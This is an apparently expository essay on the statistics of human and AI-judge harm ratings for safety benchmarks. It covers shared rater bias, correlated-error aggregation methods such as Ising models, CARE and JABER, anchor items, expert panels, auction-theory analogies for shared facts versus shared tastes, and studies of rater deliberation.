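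As a simpler check, a builder can average each group's ratings for every item and correlate the groups' averages. If the correlation is close to 1 after allowing for noise, the groups differ mostly in how they use the scale. If it is much lower, they disagree about which items are worse.

### The common component depends on who is asked

When groups do hold different views, the population's average for an item depends on how large each group is. Suppose group A would give an item an average of 30 and group B would give it 80, and the gap is not a matter of general severity. In a population that is 60% A and 40% B, the average is

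0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 80 = 50.

If the proportions are reversed, it is

0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 80 = 60.

With a cut-off of 55, the item is safe in one population and harmful in the other, though nobody has changed their mind.

The split between c and p also depends on the rater population. In the first population, group A is 20 points below the average and group B is 30 above it. In the second, A is 30 below and B is 20 above. A view that counts as a large personal departure in one population can be close to the common view in another.

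With a small panel, the label also depends on which raters happen to be drawn. Suppose everyone gives exactly their group's average, and a builder draws three raters from the first population. The panel's average exceeds 55 whenever at least two of the three belong to group B, which happens 35% of the time. In the second population, it happens 65% of the time. A single panel's label is therefore weak evidence even about which population the raters came from.

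High reliability means that new raters from the same population would produce similar averages, so it does not solve the problem. Raters outside the United States could give the PluriHarms prompts quite different averages that are just as reliable.

A builder who knows each rater's group can calculate the average rating for any mix of the two groups. If group A's share is w, the average is 80 − 50w, which crosses the cut-off of 55 when the groups are equally large. This reweighting is less precise when one group has few raters. Suppose ten people rate the item and the target is an equal mix. With the variances above, the typical error is 5.9 points if five raters come from each group and 7.4 points if eight come from A and two from B. If no raters come from B, reweighting cannot estimate that group's view.

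## Bias that all raters share

Reweighting corrects a label when a panel has the wrong mix of groups, but it does not correct an error that every group makes. From here on, we assume that each item has a true harm, h, and that the common component, c, also includes a shared bias, b.

Raters can make the same mistakes for many reasons. They read the same instructions, and if these are unclear, most people may fill the gap with the same wrong guess. They use the same interface, where a slider that starts at 50 may keep everyone's answers near the middle. Alarming words also push people's ratings in the same direction. For example, a question about how to kill a child process is about computing, but many raters won't know that. Raters also make the same mistakes when they lack the same knowledge, as with the painkiller answer.

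### A limit that more raters cannot raise

In the invented example, c has a variance of 300. Suppose that 240 of this comes from true harm and 60 from shared bias, and that the two are uncorrelated. With severity removed, the average of k ratings has a variance of

240 + 60 + 400 / k.

Adding raters shrinks only the last term, which comes from p and e.

| Raters per item | Reliability | Share of variance from true harm | Typical error in estimating h |
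|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 21.4 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 8.0 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.80 | 7.7 |

With 100 raters, the label is almost perfectly reliable, but true harm accounts for only 0.79 of its variance. Adding more raters could raise that share by at most 0.01.

A benchmark like this can also rank a less accurate safety filter above a more accurate one. A filter that predicted true harm exactly would have a correlation of 0.89 with the 100-rater average, while one that had also learned the raters' bias, and so predicted c exactly, would have a correlation of 0.99.

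The damage a shared bias does depends on its form. If people underrate every item by 10 points, the average falls but the items stay in the right order, so the bias only affects decisions based on a fixed cut-off. The order also stays correct if people underrate all differences in harm by a fifth. The 60 units in the example are more damaging because they raise some items' ratings and lower others for reasons unrelated to harm.

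### When only some raters share an error

If only part of a panel shares an error, the ratings contain a trace of it, but a method that assumes independent errors will misread that trace. The three-rater calculation recovered accuracies of 0.90 for Mia, 0.80 for Omar and 0.75 for Ruth from how often each pair agreed. Now suppose that alarming wording sometimes fools Mia and Omar on the same items, although each is wrong no more often than before. They are both wrong on 5% of items instead of 2%, and they agree on 80% of items instead of 74%. Their average product rises from 0.48 to 0.60, so

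θ(Mia)² = 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.80,

and her estimated accuracy rises to 0.95. Omar's rises to 0.84, while Ruth's falls to 0.72. The two people who share an error now look better than they are, and the independent rater looks worse.

The resulting labels are also overconfident. Ruth disagrees with the other two raters on 22.5% of items and is right on one in six of those items. If half of all items are harmful, the new estimates give her only a 3% chance of being right when she disagrees.

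The calculation can overstate accuracy when all three raters share an error. Suppose that misleading wording makes 10% of the items look to everyone like the opposite class, and that the raters independently misjudge how an item looks at the same error rates as in the original example. Each pair then agrees exactly as often as before, so the calculation again gives 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75. Their true accuracies are 0.82, 0.74 and 0.70, but no one could detect the difference from the ratings alone.

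*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test for correlated errors that needs no true labels. It solves the general three-rater model exactly, and the solution for the share of harmful items contains a square root. If the errors on a list are uncorrelated, the solution simplifies to a fraction, as the share of a finite list must be. Correlated errors almost always make it irrational. Mia's new accuracy, (1 + √0.80) / 2, is also irrational, so it can't be the share of a finite list that she labelled correctly.

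The test is too sensitive for most practical purposes, since real samples nearly always contain some correlation. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues therefore suggest solving the model for each trio out of four raters and comparing the answers. They conjecture that if all four answers match, the errors are uncorrelated. But wording that misleads every rater is a counterexample, because all four trios would give the same wrong accuracies.

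### Modelling the links between raters

Instead of only testing for dependence, a builder can include it in the model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this for AI judges, which are language models that rate items in place of people. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Code each vote as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Within each true class, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

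exp(sum of each rater's tendency × vote + sum of each pair's link × both votes).

A positive link makes two raters more likely to vote "harmful" together, and a negative link makes this less likely. If all links are zero, the raters are independent. If the links are the same for harmful and harmless items, the best rule is still a weighted vote. If they differ, agreement between two particular raters is itself evidence about whether the item is harmful.

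Assuming that annotators' errors are independent can produce a very wrong probability for a label. In one example with three annotators, annotators 1 and 3 tend to vote alike, and annotator 2 tends to differ from them. On one item, annotator 1 votes 0 and the other two vote 1. If both classes are equally common, the correct probability that the item belongs to class 1 is 3.8%. A method that assumes independence puts it at 96.8%, even with the correct accuracy for each annotator.

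This is an extreme case. Annotators 1 and 3 usually vote against the true label, and this combination of votes occurs on only about one item in 400. Across all eight combinations, the independent method labels 83.8% of items correctly, and the correct model labels 86.2% correctly.

A second result from Balasubramanian and colleagues is more relevant to harm ratings, because every rater in it is better than chance. In an example that meets its conditions, about 40% of raters flag each harmless item. Raters agree strongly on harmful items, but not always on the right answer: four-fifths of these items are flagged by 90% of raters, and the rest by only 10%. A majority vote therefore misses a fifth of the harmful items, however many people vote. With many raters, the correct model misses almost none, because it classifies items with only 10% of the votes as harmful, given that harmless items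 get about 40%.

Doing this, however, requires knowing that the 10% and 90% items belong to the same class. The ratings show three clusters of items, and only the model's assumed form groups the outer two together. The theorem compares methods when the true model is known, and Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extended it to the algorithms that estimate the model from data.

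They also tested the approach on online comments, with six AI judges labelling each comment as toxic or not. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had marked it so. The Ising model with different links for each class matched the human label 79% of the time, compared with 72% for a weighted vote that assumes independence and 69% for a simple majority vote. The test therefore shows that modelling the links helps predict the human majority from the AI judges' labels. If people share a bias about toxicity, a method that reproduces that bias scores higher.

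### Separating hidden factors with CARE

The Ising model describes links between pairs of raters. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, instead look for the hidden factors behind the links. One factor is the quality they want to measure. The others are confounders, such as the length of an answer, which influence many judges at once. Their method for numerical scores has five steps:

1. Compute the covariance of every pair of judges, arrange the results in a matrix and invert it. If scores follow a bell curve, an entry of the inverse is zero when two judges' scores are unrelated once all the other judges' scores are known.
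2. Split the inverse into S − L. S is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, and the others represent direct links between particular judges. L is low-rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all of it, and each pattern represents a hidden factor. An algorithm looks for a split that fits the data with few links and few patterns.
3. Extract the patterns from L. Each is a list of weights, one per judge, for how strongly that judge responds to the factor.
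4. Decide which factor is quality.
5. Score each item by combining the judges' scores with the weights for that factor.

A second version handles yes/no labels and preferences. It uses S to sort the judges into three groups that have no direct links to each other, then recovers the hidden classes from products of the groups' scores.

Step 3 works only if the factors are independent and differ in strength, and their patterns of weights are orthogonal, which means roughly that they do not overlap. Otherwise, many different mixtures of the factors could give exactly the same L. Even when these conditions hold, the theory recovers the factors only up to sign and order, so the output does not show which factor is quality or whether a high value of it is good or bad.

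Step 4 therefore needs information from outside the scores. By default, Zhao and colleagues assume that the strongest factor is quality, because all good judges should respond to quality, while a confounder affects fewer of them or has a weaker effect. This assumption is risky on a benchmark of borderline items. If the items differ little in harm but a lot in how alarming they sound, alarm may be the strongest factor. Zhao and colleagues also suggest two alternatives, which are to prefer a factor that influences all competent judges about equally or to check the factors against a small set of human-rated items.

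None of these rules helps with a bias that affects all raters equally. If h affects every rater with the same strength, and so does b, both factors have the same pattern of weights. CARE would find a single factor, c, and label it as quality.

A bias that affects only some raters is easier to find, but the strongest factor may still contain part of it. Suppose three of six raters know the safe doses of medicines, and only the other three have the shared bias, which has a variance of 60. The covariance is 300 for two uninformed raters and 240 for every other pair. If individual noise is the same for all six, the strongest factor gives the uninformed raters about 13% more weight than the informed ones, because the uninformed raters agree with each other more. Zhao and colleagues' correction for overlapping patterns improved the estimates in their simulations when patterns overlapped and made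 them slightly worse otherwise.

### How well CARE performed

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public benchmarks, with 11 to 20 small and medium-sized language models as judges. On the six benchmarks with numerical scores, CARE had a lower error than majority voting, averaging and two more elaborate methods. Its largest reduction relative to majority voting was 26.8%, on a set of chatbot answers. Averaging also did much better than voting on that set, and CARE's error was only about 9% lower than averaging's. Across all six benchmarks, CARE reduced the error by a mean of 17% relative to averaging.

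On the other six data sets, which used yes/no labels or preferences, one of the two versions of CARE was the most accurate five times. The exception was a safety data set in which the judges picked the safer of two answers. MACE, an older method that models careless annotators, got 73.5% right on that data set. The two versions of CARE got 73.1% and 69.0%, so the weaker one did worse than plain averaging, which got 71.7%.

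Zhao and colleagues chose CARE's settings based on its performance on 15% of each data set, so the tests relied on some known answers. Most of those answers were human ratings, so any bias that people share counted as truth, as in the toxicity test of the Ising model.

One experiment avoids this problem. It adds emojis or a fake citation to an answer without changing its meaning, so an unbiased score should stay the same. The emojis changed the average of the judges' scores by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale and CARE's scores by 0.38. For fake citations, the changes were 0.33 and 0.23. CARE removed about a quarter of each effect.

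### When checking again adds nothing

Builders often respond to a doubtful label by asking another rater to check it. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse what such checks can reveal when a bias persists from one check to the next. In their model a label is either correct or wrong, and a bias in its favour is either active or not. The log-odds that a reviewer approves the label are

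+w if it is correct, −w if it is wrong, plus d if the bias is active.

Here w measures how well reviewers can tell correct labels from wrong ones, and d is the strength of the bias. Suppose w = 1 and d = 2. Reviewers then approve a correct label without bias 73% of the time. A wrong label with bias has approval log-odds of −1 + 2 = 1, which is also 73%. Because the approval rates are the same, no number of reviews can show which case applies.

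Suppose a label is wrong and the bias is active, but the builder starts with a 70% belief that the label is correct and a 25% belief that there is a bias. If the builder ignores the bias and treats reviews as independent, 15 approvals out of 20 raise the confidence in the wrong label above 99.99%. If the builder allows for the bias, confidence settles at

0.70 × 0.75 / (0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25) = 0.875

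and stays there. The second builder is still mistaken, but knows that there is a one in eight chance of being wrong.

The two cases are unlikely to match exactly in practice, but a near match is almost as bad. If d is 2.1 instead of 2, reviewers approve the biased wrong label 75% of the time instead of 73%. Shifting the odds between the two explanations by a factor of 2.7 would take about 1,000 reviews.

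Yang and colleagues also analysed real data that come close to this situation. In a set of deliberately tricky comparisons between answers, AI judges reviewed another model's initial choices. They supported these choices 68.8% of the time when they were right and 68.5% when they were wrong. The reviews therefore gave almost no information about which choices to trust, although the second figure is imprecise because only 18 initial choices were wrong.

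A different kind of evidence can separate the two cases. Yang and colleagues prove that a new label helps on average if the bias's effect relative to accuracy differs between new labels and reviews. Their system, JABER, tracks both explanations and chooses whether to accept a label, request another review, get a new label or refer the item for a final decision.

A test of JABER used 40 factual claims and gave AI judges background notes that were sometimes false. One claim wrongly said that *The Hobbit* did not come out on 21 September 1937, and the notes supported it by giving the date as 22 September. A reviewer and a new labeller both followed the notes. JABER then referred the claim to a third model, which had not seen the notes, looked up the evidence itself and restored the correct label. JABER made no errors on the 40 claims. A simple rule that got a new label for each claim and referred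 the claim whenever the two labels disagreed also made no errors, but JABER cost about 30% less.

### From AI judges to human raters

The algebra behind these methods applies to people as well as to language models, but typical human data are harder to use because a builder has to know which ratings came from the same person, and several people have to rate the same items. Separating harm from a single confounder this way takes at least five raters, because with four raters and two hidden factors, the variances and covariances give only ten numbers for eleven unknowns. PluriHarms has 100 raters, which makes 4,950 pairs, and its 150 prompts are too few to estimate each pair's covariance well. A builder would have to treat similar raters as interchangeable.

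These studies use people mainly as the standard for judging AI, though Zhao and colleagues included two human raters in one experiment. The other judges were ten language models and two artificial judges that responded to superficial features such as length. CARE found one factor interpreted as quality and another that reflected length. The two people had weights of 0.34 on the quality factor and less than 0.1 on the length factor, so length hardly influenced them. Four language models had higher weights on the quality factor, between 0.66 and 0.80. Because the models outnumbered the people, that factor may largely reflect what the models have in common.

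Comparing raters cannot reveal a bias that affects them all equally, so the most useful lesson for human labelling may be to design the study so that the bias affects them unequally. Suppose half the raters, chosen at random, get one set of instructions and half get another, and the two sets cause unrelated errors. Two raters with the same instructions have a covariance of 240 + 60 = 300. Two raters with different instructions share only true harm, so their covariance is 240. The difference, 60, measures the variance of the bias from instructions. If both sets of instructions cause some of the same errors, the difference understates that variance.

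To measure the effect of misleading wording, one can write a plain and an alarming version of the same item, much like the answers with and without emojis. The two versions must be equally harmful, but one doesn't need to know how harmful they are. Suppose 100 people each rate the same 20 items, half in plain wording and half in alarming wording, so that each version gets 50 ratings. With the variances of the invented example, this would measure the average effect of the wording to within about one point.

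Neither design detects errors caused by missing knowledge. If nobody on the panel knows the safe dose, changing the instructions or rewording the question won't show that they are all wrong, unless the new version happens to state the dose.

### Anchor items

An anchor item is one whose true harm, h, the benchmark's builder already knows. The item's average rating from a large panel gives c, and subtracting h leaves the shared bias, b. For the painkiller answer, b is 60 − 70 = −10.

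The benefit comes from applying the correction to other items. Suppose that 40 of the 60 units of bias variance are differences between categories, such as medicine and computing, and 20 are differences between items in the same category. A builder with 30 medical anchors, each rated ten times, finds that people underrate them by 10 points on average. Adding 10 points to the other medical items removes most of the bias they share as a category, because the correction is typically off by only about 1.4 points. If the builder does the same for every category, the limit on the share of variance from true harm rises from 0.80 to about 0.92.

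With yes/no labels, anchors directly measure how often raters are wrong, including how often they are wrong together. If a panel's majority misses 20 of 100 harmful anchors, its miss rate on similar items is about 20%, give or take 4 points. This estimate is valid even if raters' errors are not independent.

A method such as CARE needs fewer anchors, because they only have to show which factor is harm and which direction is worse. The version for yes/no labels can use harmful and harmless items, each with and without the confounder. Including all four kinds matters because if every harmful anchor also sounds alarming and every harmless one sounds mild, a factor for alarm fits the anchors as well as a factor for harm.

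Anchors have two main weaknesses. First, someone must still convert the facts into a score, since knowing that a dose is dangerous does not show whether its harm is 70 or 85 on a 0 to 100 scale. Second, anchors may be unlike the items that need correction. Most will come from technical subjects, because it is easier to establish the truth about a drug dose than about a humiliating joke. If raters underrate chemical dangers but overrate rude language, a correction based on chemical anchors would make the labels for rude language worse.

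### Expert panels and who vouches for the anchors

A few experts can remove a bias that comes from missing knowledge. In the invented example, the average rating from laypeople has an error variance of at least 60, however many there are. If experts have no shared bias but are otherwise as noisy as other raters, the average of k experts has an error variance of 400 / k. Seven experts would therefore estimate true harm better than any number of laypeople, though three experts would do worse than a hundred laypeople.

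But experts may have learned the same mistakes from the same textbooks, and they may be so used to a danger that they underrate it. If their shared bias has a variance of 30, it takes 14 experts to beat the lay panel of unlimited size, and if the variance is above 60, no number of experts would be enough.

Experts who agree may still share a bias. Yang and colleagues analyse a data set of expert reviews in science and engineering. On 76 items where two experts had already agreed, a third, working independently, agreed with them on 75. This is strong evidence that such labels are reliable, but weaker evidence that they are valid, because a misconception common to the profession would produce the same agreement. The 76 items also exclude those on which the first two experts disagreed, so they are probably easier than average.

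The same problem affects anchors that rest on expert opinion. If a panel of doctors sets the true harm of the medical anchors, b measures how far other raters differ from the doctors, and any error the doctors share passes into every corrected label. A second panel could check the first, but its agreement would mean little if its errors had the same source. Yang and colleagues found evidence of this in language models. In tests where a computer program could verify the answer, a second model was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat the first model's error if both came from the same family than if they came from different families. For people, the equivalent might be to combine doctors with pharmacists and poison-centre staff, who learn about overdoses in different ways.

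A company can vouch for its own anchors if the question is whether an answer breaks its written policy, because it wrote the policy and can say what it meant. But h then stands for breaking the policy, and the policy may be wrong about what causes harm. For a physical danger, researchers can eventually use measured outcomes to correct both the policy and the experts. An insult has no comparable measurement, so any anchor for it depends on someone's judgement.

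## Telling a shared fact from shared tastes

An anchor item can correct a bias that raters share only if the item has a true level of harm. The common component, c, may be the raters' joint estimate of that level, or only an overlap between their personal values.

Auction economists face the same question about bids, and they have proved that bids alone cannot answer it.

### Why bids fit both explanations

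In 1996 Laffont and Vuong showed that any model with a common value predicts exactly the same bids as some model with affiliated private values, if the economist has only bids from auctions with the same number of bidders. Haile, Hong and Shum (2004), in *Nonparametric Tests for Common Values in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, note that this leaves out evidence from changes in the number of bidders and from a minimum price high enough to keep some bidders out.

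The reason for the result lies in how a bidder chooses her offer in a first-price auction. If she raises her bid, she wins more often but pays more whenever she wins. At her best bid these effects balance, which gives

value of winning = bid + G / g.

G is the probability that her bid beats every rival's, given what she knows, and g is how fast that probability rises as she raises the bid. Suppose she bids $40 million, her chance of winning is 50%, and each extra million adds 5 percentage points. Then G / g is $10 million, so winning must be worth $10 million more to her than her bid, or $50 million. Bidding another million would add 5 percentage points to her chance of a $10 million profit, for an expected gain of half a million. She would pay the extra million half the time, so the expected cost is also half a million.

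An economist with enough bids can estimate G and g and so calculate the bidder's $50 million figure, but that figure has two possible meanings. If values are private, the tract is worth $50 million to her. If the value is common, $50 million is what she would think the tract was worth if she learned that her strongest rival's survey was exactly as favorable as hers. That case matters because a slightly higher bid changes the outcome only when she and her strongest rival are about to tie. Her own survey, taken alone, might suggest $60 million.

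Athey and Haile turn this into a short proof. They start with any common-value model and compute this figure for every bidder. They then consider a second model in which each bidder's figure is her private value. Each bidder faces the same rival bids and the same trade-off as before, so she bids the same amount as before. Athey and Haile also give a counting argument. An auction with n bidders yields n bids, but the model contains n signals and n values.

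### The same equivalence for ratings

No published work appears to state this result for harm ratings, so what follows is an argument by analogy. It is simpler than the auction version, because honest raters have no strategy to allow for. Suppose Mia and Omar label 1,000 items:

| | Omar: harmful | Omar: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Mia: harmful | 400 | 100 |
| Mia: harmless | 100 | 400 |

One explanation is that half the items really are harmful, and that Mia and Omar each classify an item correctly about 89% of the time, with independent errors. Another is that each of them objects to half the items on personal grounds, often the same ones because they grew up with similar norms. Under the first explanation, one of them is wrong about each of the 200 disputed items, while under the second neither has made any errors.

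The same construction works for any number of raters and any scale. If each person reports a best estimate of one harm level, we can reinterpret those estimates as personal values without changing any number in the table of ratings. Repeat ratings don't distinguish the two cases either, because a lasting misunderstanding affects a person's ratings as consistently as a lasting conviction. The reliability of an average, the distribution recovered by Kotlarski's lemma and the accuracies in the Dawid–Skene model can therefore all be interpreted as describing shared tastes instead of a shared fact. Under that interpretation, a rater's "accuracy" is how far she shares the prevailing taste.

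### The number of bidders

Haile and colleagues distinguish shared facts from shared tastes in auctions by using the winner's curse, which affects bidders only if the value has a common part. Suppose a tract is equally likely to hold oil worth $100 million or no oil, and surveys give readings from 0 to 1. A reading of exactly 0.8 is four times as likely if there is oil as if there is none. A reading of 0.8 or less occurs in 64% of surveys if there is oil and 96% if there is none.

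If a company and its strongest rival both have readings of 0.8 and there are no other bidders, the odds of oil are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and the tract is worth $94 million on average. Each further bidder must have had a lower reading, which multiplies the odds by 0.64 / 0.96, or two-thirds. The average falls to $88 million with four bidders and $38 million with ten. If values were private, the tract's value to the company would not depend on the number of rivals.

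The formula recovers this figure from bids, so Haile and colleagues estimate it for every bid and compare its distribution in auctions with two bidders, three bidders and so on. If the figure falls as bidders are added, they reject the hypothesis that values are private. They cannot test this by comparing the bids themselves because, as Pinkse and Tan showed, stronger competition can raise or lower bids whether values are private or common.

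They applied the test to timber contracts sold by the US Forest Service. In "scaled" sales, the winner pays for the volume it cuts, so a wrong guess about the volume matters less. They consistently found no evidence of common values in these sales. In "lumpsum" sales, the winner pays its whole bid however much timber the forest yields, and companies often survey the trees themselves. The evidence for common values in lumpsum sales was mixed.

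The test depends on why the number of bidders varies. A better tract may attract more companies, and its higher value can then hide the winner's curse. Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna (2018) faced this problem in *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry in U.S. Offshore Oil Lease Auction*, which studies oil leases, the standard example of a common value. They found common values only after allowing for qualities of a tract that bidders could see and economists could not. To isolate changes in competition unrelated to those qualities, they used the number of firms that held leases on neighbouring tracts.

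### The oil that companies later found

A more direct approach is to wait for the outcome. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter studied offshore tracts that the US government sold between 1954 and 1970. The government metered what each tract produced because it charged royalties on the oil. The economists could then use the volumes, prices and costs to calculate what a tract turned out to be worth. Athey and Haile describe the method in detail.

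They then estimated the value of winning in two ways. One used only the bids and the formula above. The other, without relying on bidding theory, averaged the actual worth of tracts where a bid of a given size had tied, or nearly tied, with the best rival bid. The two figures should match if companies were estimating the oil and bidding sensibly, and the economists could not reject the hypothesis that they matched. The winner's curse was also large. A company that learned it had won with a $1 million bid should have lowered its estimate by about $2 million on tracts with few potential bidders and $5 million on tracts with more.

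Athey and Haile point out a gap even in this evidence. The calculation treats the oil's market value as the tract's value to every company, so it assumes a pure common value. The size of the winner's curse found this way is therefore not evidence against private values. Similarly, the number of poisonings an answer causes measures how harmful it is only for someone who has already decided that poisonings are the harm in question.

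### Which further data help

Athey and Haile (2001) found in *Identification of Standard Auction Models* that random variation in the number of bidders can distinguish private from common values, even when the data cannot determine the details of either model. A benchmark builder might likewise learn that raters are estimating a shared fact without learning exactly what each of them knows.

| Further data in auctions | Use in auctions | Nearest counterpart for harm ratings |
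|---|---|---|
| Losing bids and bidders' identities | Recover private values in more cases | Every single rating, with a lasting identifier for each rater |
| Random changes in the number of bidders | Tell private from common values | Other people's reasons, shown to randomly chosen raters |
| Traits that affect one bidder's value only, such as distance from a building site | Recover correlated private values, even from winning bids | Traits that affect only what a rater objects to |
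| The object's value, once known | Test a common-value model | Measured harm |

The counterparts in the right-hand column are again an analogy. Suitable traits may be hard to find because a single trait may affect both a person's values and her information. For example, a Catholic may object more to a joke about the Church because she cares more about it, but she may also know better how other Catholics would take it. The rows on reasons and on measured harm bear most directly on fact and taste.

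### Showing raters each other's reasons

Raters who work alone face no winner's curse. Adding a colleague to the panel gives a rater no new information, so she has no reason to change her answer. Varying the size of the panel therefore can't show whether she is estimating a fact.

By definition, a value is private if other people's information would not change it. A benchmark builder can test this directly by giving one rater another's reasons and seeing whether her rating changes. Auction economists usually can't run this test because bidders such as oil companies keep their surveys secret, so they use the number of bidders as an indirect test.

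In the painkiller example, the population's average was 60, below the true harm of 70, because most people didn't know the safe dose. Suppose a pharmacist explains it. If everyone believes her, the average rises to 70 and Ruth goes from 45 to 55. Ruth is still 15 points below the average, since her belief that adults are entitled to medical information never depended on the dose. She moved 10 points because she had misjudged a fact, and the remaining gap reflects a value, or perhaps an argument she has not yet heard.

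The raters in this example disagree exactly as much after the explanation as before, although every rating has improved. A study that reports only agreement before and after a discussion would miss this improvement. The average rating is therefore also worth recording, and the original ratings are worth keeping because ratings given after a discussion are no longer independent.

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied how groups discuss disputed labels. They recruited 316 online workers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. In the other, they used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The researchers formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed each disputed case by text chat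 in two rounds, and then each member privately chose a label or marked the case "irresolvable".

For 25 of the sentences, the researchers knew the correct answer. Workers who discussed their disagreements did significantly better on these than they had at first. Two smaller groups did not detectably improve. One had 24 people who only reconsidered their answers, and the other had 26 who also saw how others had voted but did not talk to them. This suggests that exchanging reasons made the difference, though these groups were small enough that a modest benefit from seeing votes could have gone undetected.

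Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the dispute on a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or the subjective nature of the case. When everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth of the odds when nobody did. But members gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because their group had failed to agree.

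The sarcasm cases were also no harder to resolve than the factual ones, once the statistical model allowed for such explanations. So agreement alone is not a good sign that a group was discussing a fact. The payment may have contributed, because the researchers offered a 50-cent bonus whenever all members chose the expert answer, which gave people a reason to agree.

### Learning, conformity and agreeing on a rule

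People can change their answers without having learned anything. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, using 135 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users vote on who is at fault. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas, and judged each one again after a short break. During the break, three groups saw different information about the forum's verdicts but no arguments. A control group saw neither and picked topics for the dilemma instead.

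| Information shown | Changed verdict or became less confident | Became more confident, if not already at the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How many users agreed and disagreed | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The more users disagreed with a participant, the more likely she was to weaken her judgement. This could be conformity, but it could also be sensible learning, since a person who thinks there is a right answer should take a large majority against her as evidence that she is wrong. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It does suggest that if a builder shows raters both votes and reasons, some raters would have changed their judgements after seeing the votes alone.

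These results, taken with the study by Schaekermann and colleagues, suggest that votes can change people's answers without making the answers more accurate. But the evidence comes from different tasks, neither of which was rating AI output.

Schaekermann and colleagues also looked for groupthink. About half of the discussions that began two against one ended with everyone adopting the majority's answer. They conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink. But the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved, so the majority could still have won most of the resolved cases. A better check would compare how often the majority and the minority each persuaded the other side.

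Some dissenters may also stop voting without changing their minds, which can make a group look more united than it is. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) found that after a platform published a group's verdict, users kept discussing the case but expressed fewer judgements of their own.

Annotators can also reach agreement by settling on a rule. For *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), annotators labelled sentences from reviews of scientific papers as toxic or not, then discussed the ones they disagreed about. Their Cohen's kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.92. In one dispute, an annotator found the word "just" belittling in a question asking whether a better method wouldn't "just" be to use certain data directly. The annotators eventually agreed that a word outside their list of emotive expressions should count as assertive,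 not toxic, if removing it would weaken the criticism.

The annotators had chosen a rule where the instructions left the question open, and another group might have chosen a different one. The new kappa shows that the annotators could apply their rule consistently, but it is hard to say what they had learned about harm.

In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), annotators with different viewpoints met repeatedly to label online comments, and several said that hearing colleagues' thinking had refined their own approach. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports something similar for labels of anti-autistic language, where written guidelines and examples had not been enough. These accounts show that people found the discussions helpful, but not whether they had learned a fact, adopted a rule or given way to a confident colleague, because they might describe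 all three in much the same words.

A better experiment would randomly assign raters to three groups. One would rate the items again with no new information, another would see only the panel's votes, and the third would see only the panel's reasons, without being told how many people held them. All would answer in private. The builder would then have everyone rate new items on the same subject without seeing votes or reasons. A rater who has learned the safe dose of a painkiller should also rate other answers about that drug more accurately, whereas one who merely went along with the panel should not.

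Another check is to have several separate panels discuss the same item. If the members of each panel agree with one another but the panels settle on different labels, the agreement came from the course of each discussion. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, raise the concern that early remarks can cascade into different verdicts on similar cases. To study this, they devised a way to reconvene the same jury without its members realising, by changing the pseudonyms they see. Schaekermann and colleagues published data on up to 16 separate discussions of each of their most disputed cases, so part of this comparison could be done without new raters.

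### Sorting the disagreements that remain

Some data sets record why raters still disagree. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic comments, annotators went back over their work with access to each other's choices and corrected their mistakes. They then put each disagreement into one of four categories:

- error, where somebody had made a mistake
- orthogonal, where the different answers were all correct
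- conditional, where the disagreement followed from an earlier one, such as whether the comment was toxic at all
- disjunct, where none of these explanations fitted.

Only the last category might reflect a difference in values, and even there the annotators may have overlooked a factual dispute. The first category also carries a risk, because an annotator who is outnumbered may decide that her answer was a mistake.

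In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators used "Cannot say" when they agreed that nobody could determine whether a recording was toxic, for instance because it depended on who was speaking, and "No consensus" when they still disagreed after a discussion. Items marked "Cannot say" need more information, while those marked "No consensus" may reflect values that no information would change. Chen and Zhang (2023) draw a similar distinction, adding context to ambiguous items and sending disputed ones to a discussion that produces new guidelines.

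### Measured harm

Some harm ratings can be checked against measured outcomes. A rater who calls an answer about laboratory methods extremely dangerous may be predicting that it would enable a beginner to do something they otherwise couldn't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

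A panel that had rated these models' help as highly dangerous for that reason would have to reconsider, at least for novices and tasks like these. Having more people reread the answers could not have provided this evidence.

The trial is a much coarser check than the oil records. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter had an outcome for each tract, while the trial measured the effect of AI help as a whole and did not measure h for any single answer. A non-significant result also does not rule out a real effect. If the novices were split evenly and half of each group would normally finish, a difference of up to about 16 percentage points could easily arise by chance. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. Unlike the text of an answer, models' ability to help novices changes over time, so such measurements need repeating.

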